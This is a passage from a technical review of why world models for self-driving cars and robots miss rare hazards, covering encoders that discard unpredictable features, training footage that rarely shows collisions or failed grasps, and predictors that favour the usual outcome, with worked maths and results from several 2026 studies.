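With its standard settings, LeWorldModel encoded the scoreboard but not the ball. Tuning recovered most of the information about the ball, but not the cactus. The Sensorimotor World Model, which learns by inferring the player's action from two successive latents, encoded the bats because the player controls them. MotionJEPA is also trained to predict, from two successive latents, an encoding of the difference between the two images. Anything that moves appears in that difference, whether or not the player controls it. After five steps of rollout, though, MotionJEPA's error for the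 cactus had grown from 0.01 to 0.24, so the dynamics model can predict a hazard poorly even when the encoder preserves it.

### Speed is missing from a single frame

A car 20 metres away will arrive in two seconds if it approaches at 10 metres per second, and in ten seconds if it approaches at 2 metres per second. The two cases look the same in a single sharp frame.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a short proof. Let $q_t$ be the positions of everything in the scene. Without motion blur, the image depends only on those positions, $x_t = g(q_t)$, and therefore so does a latent made from that one image:

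$$z_t = E(g(q_t)).$$

No encoder, whatever its size or training, can put the velocities into $z_t$ unless the positions determine them. If the predictor has only this latent and the action, its best prediction under squared error is an average over all the velocities the object might have had.

Results from the released LeWorldModel networks are consistent with the proof. On four benchmarks, linear probes explained 94–98% of the variation in position but predicted velocity no better than chance. They failed on velocity even when given three successive latents, although three positions are in principle enough to calculate it. The benchmarks may be part of the reason, since in one of them objects stop almost at once when nothing is pushing them, so a model has little need to encode their speed.

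Zhang and colleagues' fix, TI-JEPA, adds to the latent a second code computed from the differences between successive frames. They tested it on tasks in which an object has to reach a target and stop there. Compared with a model given only the current frame, TI-JEPA ended 55% closer to the target with a pendulum and 64% closer with a pole balanced on a cart.

The proof covers less than its title suggests. GAIA-2 encodes blocks of eight frames, so its latents can contain speed. A predictor that receives several past latents may also be able to infer speed. In an early comparison, TI-JEPA showed no advantage because the rival model had three frames of history. Speed is harder to infer for a hazard that has only just come into view, because the model has few earlier frames of it.

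### The case for discarding detail

People who build predictive latents discard detail on purpose, and with good reason, because errors in predicting irrelevant detail can mislead a planner. A planner often compares actions by the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the goal. Suppose this distance is 1 unit smaller for the better of two actions. If the latent also contains 100 numbers about leaves in the wind, each with a random prediction error of variance 0.1, the leaves alone make the distance fluctuate by about 1.4 units, and the planner will often choose the worse action. Leaving out the leaves removes this source of error, makes the latent smaller and reduces the compute needed to predict it.

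Experiments support this. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the encoder in their robot model, latents from a pixel autoencoder worked less well in unfamiliar conditions than latents from two general-purpose vision encoders. The clearest case is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), the model that raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. H-JEPA has several levels, each with its own latent and each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. At the higher levels, the pose of the robot's four legs fades from the latent, but the robot's position remains, which the planner needs to find a route. Another model that also planned at several timescales, but used a single latent for all of them, succeeded only a little over half as often. So the gain came partly from dropping detail and partly from dividing up the plan.

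In another H-JEPA test, the robot shares four rooms with a second object that usually moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. The model's higher levels lose track of this object because a long prediction is likely to span a jump. The loss does no harm in this test, since the object is only a distraction. But if touching the object were fatal, its movements would be just as hard to predict, and the encoder would still discard it.

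The lowest level still represents the object, but that may not help. H-JEPA's lower-level planner scores actions by converting their predicted outcomes into the latent of the level above and comparing them with a subgoal there. An object missing from the upper latent can affect the score only by changing where the robot is predicted to end up.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether unpredictable features can safely be treated as irrelevant. The images were 12 by 12 pixels, with a patch in one corner that was randomly light or dark at each step. To earn a reward, an agent had to choose the action that matched the patch. The patch covered 6% of the image and was light half the time, so it wasn't very small and neither shade was rare.

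An encoder that learned by reconstruction kept the patch perfectly. A probe read the patch correctly from a predictive encoder's latent 51% of the time, which is about chance. When Pendharkar enlarged the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024, the probe's accuracy rose only to 56%. In a second, similar environment, a predictive encoder kept the patch perfectly if the patch never changed, so unpredictability was the cause of the loss.

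A predictive encoder has a reason to keep a child who is already visible in the road. The child may appear without warning but then usually stays in view for a second or more, and during those frames a good guess is that the child will still be there. The encoder is more likely to discard hazards that last only a few frames, or that pass in and out of view behind parked cars. The risk is also greater for a model that predicts in long steps, because the whole event can fall between two of them.

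Pendharkar's remedy was to train the encoder to predict rewards as well. Labels on 2% of the steps, or 400 steps, raised the probe's accuracy to 77%, and labels on 5% raised it to 100%. But the patch mattered at every step, while a hazard might appear in only one clip in 10,000. At that rate, 400 clips chosen at random have only about a 4% chance of including the hazard, so a developer would have to find the hazards first and label those.

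An encoder can apparently learn to ignore scenery without rewards. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found that in three large pretrained encoders the main direction of variation mostly reflected the background and the layout of the scene. They added a second encoder, trained without rewards, that places two states close together if similar states follow from them. The resulting latent was up to ten times smaller, and planning with it was less affected by changes of background. But the distractions in their tests had no bearing on the task, whereas Pendharkar's patch determined which action was right. In Pendharkar's experiments, none of the predictive methods kept an important surprise unless rewards, or actions already chosen in response to it, marked it as important.

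### Keeping the signal and the detail

A developer can avoid choosing between the two kinds of latent by training for reconstruction and prediction together, as Scardecchia and Yang did with robot videos. They first tried this on artificial data, where it is easier to see what the latent keeps. Each observation consisted of 102 numbers. Two were the signal, which changed by a known amount with each action, and the other 100 were noise, redrawn at every step.

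With a latent of 100 numbers, training on reconstruction alone kept most of the observation. But all 102 numbers in the observation vary about equally, so this objective did not favor the signal. The resulting latent was as hard to predict as the raw data. Training on prediction alone kept the signal and lost nearly all the rest. Weighting the two objectives equally gave a latent that reconstructed the observation nearly as well as reconstruction alone, with an error in predicting the next latent almost 50 times lower. The combination also recovered the signal at every latent size tested, down to 10 numbers.

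This test has two signal numbers and 100 noise numbers, and a sudden hazard would be among the noise. The combined objective kept the noise because the latent had room for almost everything. A latent of 10 numbers that holds the signal has room for about eight of the noise numbers, and neither objective favours the dangerous ones.

In the robot videos, prediction and reconstruction did compete. As Scardecchia and Yang increased the weight on prediction from 0 to 0.7, the share of the latent's variance that a linear predictor could not explain fell from 21% to 7%, while the reconstruction error rose by 54%. When the decoder was also given a past frame, a weight of 0.5 made the error no worse than for ordinary reconstruction, and the unpredictable share was about half as large. Scardecchia and Yang did not test this method on hazards, but it may suit them, because the decoder can copy the unchanged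 street from the earlier frame, which leaves more of the latent for whatever has just appeared.

### Rare features can share space

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a latent drops an object because it is rare, which is what the variance calculation for the child and the cloud suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in the plane like the corners of a pentagon.

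Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but only when two are present together. If each appears independently with probability $p$, the benefit of storing one is proportional to $p$ and the harm from interference between two is proportional to $p^2$. The harm therefore shrinks faster than the benefit as features become rarer. If each feature appears once in 10,000 frames, a given pair coincides once in 100 million. The decoder also has a nonlinear step, which a linear autoencoder lacks, that can remove small amounts of interference.

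The objection refutes the claim that a compact latent has no room for rare events, but it does not show that a real encoder will learn them. Even in the toy models, a feature disappears if it contributes too little to the loss, and a distant child contributes little because it is small in the image as well as rare. The toy models also trained on unlimited artificial examples. With limited footage, an encoder may never get enough examples of a hazard to learn the arrangement that would store it efficiently.

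The predictive latents had enough room for the ball and the cactus. They had 192 numbers, and the games that Karmann and colleagues designed have at most eight quantities to track, apart from speeds. The ball and the cactus were lost because training did too little to make the encoder keep them, so "compression" is a misleading name for what happens. Developers should expect little improvement from only enlarging such a latent, and would do better to change the training objective. More space should help a reconstruction latent, because the encoder then has to leave out less.

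None of these experiments used footage of real accidents, so it is unknown how often a commercial driving model loses a hazard this way. The explanation also fits some hazards much better than others. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input should preserve Waymo's broken-down truck because it is large, and one that favours slowly changing features should preserve it because it stands still. Unless the truck looks so unfamiliar that the encoder misrepresents it, a model that fails to predict a crash into it probably fails for another reason, such as a lack of collisions in its training video.

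## The view that the training footage lacks the bad outcomes

On this view, a world model predicts no crash because it has learned its footage correctly, and the footage contains almost no crashes. In Waymo's scene of a broken-down truck blocking the road, the encoder may represent the truck accurately. But if every car in the training video stops behind such a truck or steers around it, the model will predict that the approaching car does the same. The problem is coverage, meaning how well the training data include the situations and actions that a planner or tester will later ask about.

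### Situations never filmed, and dangers filmed only with safe endings

Some situations never appear in the footage. A fleet may drive for years without filming a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies facing the traffic. Other dangerous situations appear many times but almost always end well, as when a child steps off the kerb and the driver brakes in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* calls this second gap survivorship bias. The widely used driving datasets nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM consist almost entirely of collision-free driving, because nobody can safely stage real crashes in large numbers and the drivers of the recording vehicles resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. A model trained on such footage therefore learns what follows a dangerous situation almost entirely from cases that ended without a collision. The paper reports that two existing models,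 when given dashcam images from just before real accidents, often continued the scene without the collision.

Robot data have a similar bias for a different reason. People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task, so most recordings show the task going right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Happy Path* that a robot world model's training data rarely show what happens when a gripper closes a centimetre off target and the object tips, slides or slips.

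Recording ten times as much driving will capture some situations that the first batch lacked, but it won't help much with the shortage of bad outcomes. Dangerous moments that end safely will also increase tenfold, so the share that ends badly stays the same.

### What a faithful model learns from safe endings

Suppose that a certain situation, say a child with a ball at the kerb, would end in a collision 20% of the time if the driver did nothing, and that safety drivers avert 95% of those collisions by braking. The share of recordings that end in a collision is

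$$c\,(1-a) = 0.20 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.01,$$

where $c$ is the collision rate without intervention and $a$ is the share of collisions that the drivers avert. Of 1,000 recordings, 200 were heading for a collision, the drivers prevented 190, and 10 happened.

A model that predicts a collision 1% of the time matches these data exactly, and 1% is the correct rate for this situation when a safety driver is at the wheel. But a planner deciding whether to brake needs the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake, which is 20%.

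Telling the model whether the car brakes in each recording may be enough, depending on when the drivers braked. The table compares two imaginary drivers, assuming that braking always prevents the collision.

| Driver | Recordings without braking | Collisions among them | Collision rate without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes in 95% of these situations at random | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Brakes only if a collision is coming, and notices 95% of them | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |

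Both drivers produce a log with ten collisions in 1,000 recordings. A model can learn from the first driver's log how dangerous it is not to brake. In the second driver's log, most recordings without braking are ones where nobody needed to brake, so the model learns that not braking is safe. Real safety drivers are much more like the second driver, because their job is to judge when to brake.

A planner that uses this model might assign a penalty of 100 to a collision and 5 to the delay and discomfort of braking. The true expected penalty for not braking is then 20, so the car should brake. But the planner calculates 1.2 from the model's predictions, so the car keeps going. Better safety drivers make this underestimate worse. If they averted 99.5% of the collisions, the planner would calculate about 0.1.

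The error shrinks if the model can use the same cue as the driver. Suppose the child looks towards the road in the 200 dangerous recordings and in no others. In ten of those 200, the car failed to brake, and it hit the child each time. A model could learn the right rule, but from only ten examples. If the encoder drops the child's glance, however, the dangerous and harmless recordings look alike and the estimate falls back to 1.2%. Compression and missing data can therefore together cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

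*SAFER* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for driving. A planner that stays within the situations covered by the data can hardly do better than the drivers in the data, while one that explores further relies on a model that is wrong there. Widening the coverage requires experience of failure, which *SAFER* gets in a simulator from partly trained driving agents and scripted mistakes from which the car can recover.

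### One recorded action for each situation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a small result about why such data leave the effect of an action open. Let $x$ be the situation, $a$ the action and $f(x,a)$ a model's prediction of success or failure. Suppose that whoever recorded the data always acted in the same way in the same situation, so that $a = \pi(x)$. Now define a second model that ignores the action:

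$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

A model that accounts for braking and a model that ignores it make the same prediction on every recorded example, so they have exactly the same training loss. The proof shows only that fitting the data doesn't require a network to learn the effect of braking. A trained network may still learn it from related situations in which drivers did different things.

To see what kind of data would help, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations of simulated robot tasks and altered the actions from some point onwards, for instance by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They ran each altered sequence to check whether it failed, then fine-tuned a released robot model on the results. The model scores each action sequence by its expected success, and they counted a prediction as optimistic if a failing sequence scored above 0.5.

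After fine-tuning on the official data alone, the model was optimistic about 79.5% of 484 failing sequences. Repeating the failures in that data more often only lowered the figure to 78.3%. Adding the altered demonstrations lowered it to between 30% and 43% over four training runs, averaging 38%. Xu and colleagues also compared 140 altered demonstrations that failed with 140 new failures by the robot's own policy, using the same amount of training. The optimism rate was 46.9% with the altered demonstrations and 66.9% with the policy's failures. The average difference in score between successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations but only 0.014 with the policy's failures, so the policy's failures mainly lowered the model's scores for all actions, whether they succeeded or failed.

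An altered demonstration shares its beginning with a successful one, so the model sees two actions and two outcomes for the same situation. This is probably why the model learns more from it, although the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. However, in the run with the lowest optimism, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. On a separate set of simulated tasks, the model still could not distinguish success from failure. The method also helped with a real robot arm moving a cup, reducing the number of failing sequences with success-like predictions from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

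Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested whether two driving models could predict what would have happened in a recorded episode if the car had acted differently. They used a simulator, which can play out both versions, and found that the models' predictions did not match the alternative outcomes. They then improved both models' predictions without any training, by shifting what the recording showed into the view the car would have had and leaving the model to fill in only the rest. Some of the error therefore came from poor use of available evidence and can be reduced without more footage. The test covered only short periods in which other road users do not react to the change, so it excludes cases such as a driver behind having to brake as well.

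### Coverage gaps in 210 simulated tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026) make the most thorough case for the data explanation in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and call it "primarily a data coverage problem". To test this, they needed a model whose training data they knew completely and a way to check its predictions, so they assembled MMBench2, 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including arcade games, walking robots and robot arms. The simulators remain available, so researchers can compare any predicted future with the true one.

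Hansen and Wang held out ten tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on the other 200, with about 100 million parameters in the tokenizer and 250 million in the dynamics model. The recordings mix expert behaviour with random actions, inaction, human play and expert actions that the researchers deliberately spoiled, so they resemble the first imaginary driver's log more than most driving data do. The amount of footage per task is still very uneven, with the 20 largest tasks supplying 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supplying 0.7%.

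The model failed in three ways. In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer encodes the current scene incorrectly, before any prediction begins. For example, given a maze that was not in its training data, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of another maze. In action-marginalized hallucination, the dynamics model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they conclude that the model was not using the actions. In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout reaches an impossible state, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than a video that repeats the last real frame.

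A hazard can disappear in several ways. The tokenizer may replace an overturned lorry with an ordinary one, the dynamics model may predict the same clear road whether or not the car brakes, or a pedestrian may fade away halfway through a rollout.

### Three signals of failure

Hansen and Wang found three quantities that predict these failures and need no labels or extra training. One is the round-trip residual. The program decodes a predicted latent $\hat{z}$ into a picture, encodes the picture again, and measures how far the result has moved:

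$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - E(D(\hat{z})) \rVert.$$

The first measure is how much a latent changes during processing, which is a lot when the latent corresponds to no familiar picture. Flow instability measures how much the model's guess at the final latent shifts during the later denoising steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. All three also rise when the scene contains a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change from one latent to the next.

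They tested the signals on 9,000 clips held out from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that a higher signal went with a worse prediction. To compare whole tasks they used the AUROC, the probability that a task on which the model fails has a higher signal than one on which it doesn't. Chance would give 0.5. The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 for divergence. The divergence scores are unimpressive, since the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 on its own.

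A high signal means that the model's prediction is uncertain, which is not quite the same as a lack of data. Maps of four tasks show the residual rising in places that are rare in the training data. But the number of training frames for a task, the simplest measure of coverage, predicted failure barely better than chance, at 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence. A measure based on the distance to the nearest known examples did better, at 0.81 and 0.73. Footage close to the situation in question seems to matter most, and hours of near-identical footage seem to add little.

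The signals are also better at detecting situations that nobody filmed than at detecting survivorship bias. If a model has a thousand recordings of a child at the kerb and 990 of them end safely, its predictions will agree with one another and decode into familiar pictures. All three signals will probably be low, even though the prediction given to the planner is wrong. This limits their use as a warning while a car is driving.

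### The same latent size, before and after new footage

The tokenizer results give the clearest comparison between this view and the compression explanation. Hansen and Wang measured the quality of the tokenizer's reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), where higher is better. The ratio was 38.3 dB on ten tasks from the training set, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.2% of the brightness range. On the ten new tasks it was 17.3 dB, or about 14%. After fine-tuning on data that included footage of the new tasks, the ratio on those tasks was 38.0 dB.

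The latent for each frame had 4,096 numbers throughout, which was enough to represent the new scenes. The tokenizer needed only training on such scenes. A developer who attributed the 17.3 dB result to a small latent would have enlarged it unnecessarily.

The experience can also come from video of other things, though. Hansen and Wang also tried the tokenizer of the video generator Wan 2.1, which has the same latent size per frame and was trained on far more video. Without fine-tuning, it reached 36.5 dB on the familiar tasks and 36.6 dB on the new ones. A driving company that starts from a broadly trained tokenizer may therefore have little trouble of this kind. Its coverage gaps would then lie mostly in the dynamics, meaning how scenes develop and respond to actions. Even then, a score averaged over the whole frame could hide the tokenizer's failure to preserve a distant child in the image.

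### Rebalancing and 50 new trajectories per task

If gaps in the data cause the failures, filling them should help. Hansen and Wang started with the easiest method, drawing training examples evenly across tasks instead of across frames, so that short robot tasks appeared as often as long Atari games. They trained both parts of the model this way for 30,000 more steps. On held-out clips from the 200 tasks, rollouts improved by 0.88 dB and the model became more sensitive to actions. On the ten new tasks, reconstruction barely changed, going from 17.4 to 17.2 dB, and rollouts stayed more than 12 dB worse than repeating the last frame. The coverage explanation predicts this, because changing the proportions of the footage does not add a maze that was missing from it.

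They then collected 50 trajectories for each new task, using several methods, and fine-tuned the model on each collection. In one method, curiosity, a planner used the model to search for actions that would lead to a high round-trip residual and carried them out in the simulator, so that the new data came from the places where the model's predictions were least certain. The table shows the results on the new tasks. The last column gives the score, from 0 to 1, of a planner that used the model to choose its actions. Random actions scored 0.118.

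| New data (50 trajectories per task) | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout compared with repeating the last frame (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rebalanced model) | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Inaction | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

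Fifty trajectories were enough to turn useless rollouts into fairly good ones, and curiosity-driven data collection came within about 10% of the planning score from expert data, without an expert. The data also had to contain the right behaviour. Recordings in which the agent did nothing helped the tokenizer learn what the new scenes look like, but they made planning worse than adding no new data. Random actions had the same effect. A model can therefore predict future images much better and still lead to worse planning, although each planning score comes from only three attempts per task.

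Using curiosity to learn about hazards is dangerous on real roads, because a car that sought out situations its model could not predict would eventually seek out collisions. The method works in a simulator because a crash there does no damage, but the simulator must already model crashes accurately.

### Robots that grasp the fruit only in the prediction

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test on real hardware, with a benchmark for robot world models built from 335 recorded episodes. A model receives the first camera image of an episode and the exact movements that the robot, or in some episodes a human hand, then made. It generates a video, which the benchmark compares with the real recording. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. The episodes in which people controlled the movements last about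 two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail.

In one episode, the real gripper closes beside the fruit and comes up empty, but the generated video shows the arm making the same movement and lifting the fruit.

Duan and colleagues scored outcomes by having a vision-language model write short statements about the real scene at the end of each attempt, such as which cup contains water, and then check them against the generated frame. On complete episodes with the AgiBot G2 robot, the best of the five models, GE-Sim 2.0, satisfied about 60% of the statements. The other four satisfied between 33% and 42%. Many statements concern objects that the robot did not touch in that attempt, so a model satisfies some of them just by leaving those objects as they were.

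The models reproduced the robot's movements much more accurately than those of the objects. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely positions matched the real video over the first 30 seconds, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm and 45 for the objects, and a smaller model, IRASim, scored 79 and 29. The models receive the arm's movements as input but must predict what happens to the objects. All seven models in the benchmark showed this gap, on every type of robot and on human hands.

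A lack of failures in the training data may not fully explain the imaginary grasp. *MiraBench* (2026) attributes a similar error, in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton but the model shows a clean lift, to a "learned success prior" from mostly successful training data. In *WorldOracle*, however, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the AgiBot models on 1,779 episodes in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy, so that the models would learn the consequences of mistakes. Those failures may have been too few or of the wrong kind, but the models also make the opposite error. In another episode, the robot closes every drawer and the model leaves one open. The outcome score combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how strongly the models are biased towards predicting success.

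Zhao and colleagues measured how much training on failures improves a model's predictions. They had a simulated robot grasp objects at slightly wrong positions, angles or moments, and recorded what the objects did. Before any new training, the best of five released models predicted the objects' movement only 10.4% more accurately than assuming that nothing moves, and two were less accurate than that assumption. Fine-tuning Cosmos 3 Nano on a mixture in which nearly half the examples came from failed attempts cut its average error from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. Adding two training objectives, one that gives more weight to the area of contact and one that follows points on the object's surface, lowered the error only slightly further, to 6.51 pixels.

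The new data therefore reduced the error far more than the new objectives did, but failures account for a minority of the gain. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model only on successful grasps from the simulator, and the error fell to 7.70 pixels. Replacing half of those with grasps in which the gripper closed without securing the object lowered it to 7.06. Much of the improvement thus came from adapting to the simulator. On those failed grasps, the error fell by 18%, from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels, while predictions for firmly held objects became slightly worse. The full mixture also made another model, DreamDojo, worse at predicting objects, with an error of 11.8 pixels instead of 9.6.

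There is also evidence that a model can predict failures without examples of them in its fine-tuning data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations. Given slightly altered actions, it generated missed grasps and arms that stopped short of the target. Every successful demonstration shows the object staying put before the gripper touches it, and a model can apply that lesson to a gripper that closes in the wrong place. It is harder to see where a model would learn how a car crumples. Prophet also shows only that a model can generate such failures, not that it does so whenever the real grasp would fail.

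### Where a lack of data is not enough

Hansen and Wang's study is the strongest support for this view, but it is small and entirely simulated. They leave open whether the results hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots, whose sensors are noisy and do not show everything. In most of their tasks, the current frame and the action almost completely determine the next frame, whereas in traffic, predictions may differ because a cyclist could really go either way.

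Events with low coverage are also not necessarily severe, and none of the three signals contains information about harm. A developer who collected data wherever the signals were highest could spend much of the budget on rare events that aren't especially dangerous, such as pedestrians in T-rex costumes.

The data explanation is weakest where a model lost content that its footage included, as with LeWorldModel's missing cactus and the pendulum hidden by a fixed noise pattern. In both cases, the training objective caused the loss.

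Survivorship bias has the same limit as an explanation. The log of the child at the kerb contains ten collisions in 1,000 recordings. A model that learned it faithfully would give the planner a collision probability that is far too low, but it would still generate a collision about once per hundred samples. If a model generates none in several thousand samples, the footage cannot be the whole explanation, because it included collisions.

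## The view that prediction favours the usual outcome

On this view, a rare hazard disappears when the dynamics model turns a range of possible futures into a single prediction. The training footage may include children who run into the road, and the model's latent state may accurately represent a child at the kerb, yet the child stays put in every future the model generates. A regression model averages the possible futures, so an unlikely one barely affects the prediction. A diffusion model can generate each future separately, but its samples may cover only a few of them. This would explain why a model never generates a collision even though its footage contains some, which survivorship bias can't explain.

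### Why squared error gives an average

Fix the past frames and the car's action, and let $y$ be the next frame, which can still turn out in several ways. Write $m$ for the mean of $y$ over all those outcomes and $\hat y$ for the model's single prediction. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y-m\rVert^2 + \lVert m-\hat y\rVert^2.$$

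The cross term, $2(m-\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}[y-m]$, is zero because $y$ equals $m$ on average. The first term is the spread of the real futures, which no prediction can change. The second term is zero only when $\hat y = m$. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean, $m$, even if no real future looks like it.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps out 2% of the time. Where the pedestrian would then be, the road has a brightness of 0.6 and the pedestrian's coat 0.1. The mean brightness there is $0.98 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.59$, so the averaged frame contains a trace of the pedestrian with 2% of the real contrast. That is a difference of two or three levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. If the pedestrian could be in any of ten separate, equally likely places, each trace is a tenth as strong and rounding removes it.

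Training also does little to teach the model even this trace. If the event has probability $p$ and changes the pixels by $u$, predicting the mean leaves an average squared error of $p(1-p)\lVert u\rVert^2$, and predicting an empty road leaves $p\lVert u\rVert^2$. For the pedestrian, leaving out the trace raises the error by only about 2%.

Averaging in a latent representation has the same effect. If a pedestrian has a 98% chance of waiting 3 metres from the car's path and a 2% chance of stepping into it, the mean distance is 2.94 metres, which a planner would treat as safe.

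### A lower pixel error with less motion

*Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot world model, ODEWorld, in which this kind of error seems to suppress movement in general. ODEWorld's dynamics model predicts how the latent travels from a start image to a goal image. The researchers ran ODEWorld for 64 steps on recorded demonstrations of simulated tasks and tracked the object the robot was supposed to move. The object never moved in the original model's rollouts. After they retrained the dynamics model on latents alone, the object moved, but 68% of its movement fell within three steps. In one step it jumped 36 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.

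The DART paper attributes the lack of predicted motion to the training signal. A demonstration can have 275 frames, but training compared the prediction with the truth at only about five points, and only in the latent representation. DART, the proposed fix, also compares the decoded pictures. In one pair of training runs, it lowered the average pixel error from 10.31 to 9.94 and raised the total motion from 11% to 29% of the true amount. In a second pair, the error fell from 10.21 to 10.02, but the motion also fell, from about 24% to 20%.

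Choosing between models by pixel error can favour one that produces much less motion. On the five hardest demonstrations, another variant had the lowest pixel error of any version, 13.52, but produced only about half as much motion as DART.

Chen, Li and colleagues explain this by the averaging of uncertain futures. However, their pixel error is an absolute difference, so the best prediction for each pixel is its median. If a pedestrian steps out 2% of the time, the median prediction is an empty road, without even the faint trace of a pedestrian that an average would leave. Leaving an object out can also reduce pixel error. Suppose the object covers $A$ pixels and differs from the background by 1 at each pixel. Drawing it in the wrong place gives an error of $2A$, because the pixels are wrong both where the object is drawn and where it should be. Omitting it gives an error of $A$. If a model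 has to choose between the two, omitting the object gives a lower expected error unless the model is more than half sure where the object will be.

But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for ODEWorld. SimVP, a standard video predictor trained on the same demonstrations, was given only the first and last images. It still reproduced the timing of the motion and predicted more motion in demonstrations where the real scene moved more, so the future was evidently predictable enough. Directly rewarding the amount of motion didn't fix ODEWorld, and in one attempt total motion fell to a third of DART's level.

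### How a diffusion model can generate both futures

A diffusion model averages over possible futures only within each step of noise removal. Flow matching, for example, blends the future $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $\tau x + (1-\tau)\epsilon$. In a simplified case, $x$ is a single number, 0 if the pedestrian waits and 1 if the pedestrian steps out. At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, so the best prediction of $x$ is its mean, 0.02. As $\tau$ grows, the blend becomes compatible with only one of the two futures, and the best prediction moves to 0 or 1.

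With many small steps, an exact model turns every starting noise value above about 2.05 into 1 and every lower value into 0. A standard Gaussian draw exceeds 2.05 2% of the time, so the pedestrian appears in full in one rollout in fifty instead of faintly in all of them.

The chance of seeing the event at least once in ten rollouts is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

If the model has reduced the probability to 0.2%, the chance of seeing at least one pedestrian step out in ten rollouts is $1 - 0.998^{10} \approx 2\%$. An engineer who sees none in ten rollouts has learned very little, because that result is likely with either model. After 150 rollouts the two models are easier to tell apart, since the chance of seeing none is only 5% with the accurate model and 74% with the other. But a planner that compared 20 possible actions with 150 rollouts each would need 3,000 rollouts for every decision.

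### Dice, roulette and other scenes with known odds

In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) measured whether video models get such probabilities right. They chose nine scenes whose true odds are known, such as a rolling die. For each scene, they gave six models the same first frame and text prompt 32 times, changing only the random seed. The models were Google's Veo 3.1, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0, Runway's Gen-4.5, and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and WAN-2.7. A vision-language model classified the outcome of each video and agreed with a human on 152 of 162 videos.

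The error measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert \hat p_i - p_i \rvert,$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is its share of the usable videos. It is the fraction of the probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Even a perfect model would score above zero in 32 videos by luck, so the table also gives the average score that luck alone would produce, calculated with CaliBench's formula. It leaves out models with three or fewer usable videos of a scene.

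| Scene | True odds | Luck alone | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at a fork | 1/2 each | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Person at a T-junction | 1/2 each | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Roulette colour | red and black 18/37 each, green 1/37 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Suit of a drawn card | 1/4 each | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Die | 1/6 each | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Ball falling through pegs, realistic | 11 bins, the middle one likeliest | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
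| Ball falling through pegs, animated | the same | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Lottery ball | 1/20 each | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

No model produced more than three usable videos of the ninth scene, a double pendulum. Sadeghi and colleagues could test 44 combinations of model and scene, and 28 of them differed significantly from the true odds after correction for the number of tests. The errors remained when they raised SeeDance's resolution and when they used equal video lengths for the models that allowed it.

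The models mostly concentrated on a few outcomes. Veo's die landed on the same face all 32 times. In the two scenes with pegs, most models put far more than the true 24.6% of balls in the middle bin, as expected if prediction favours the usual outcome.

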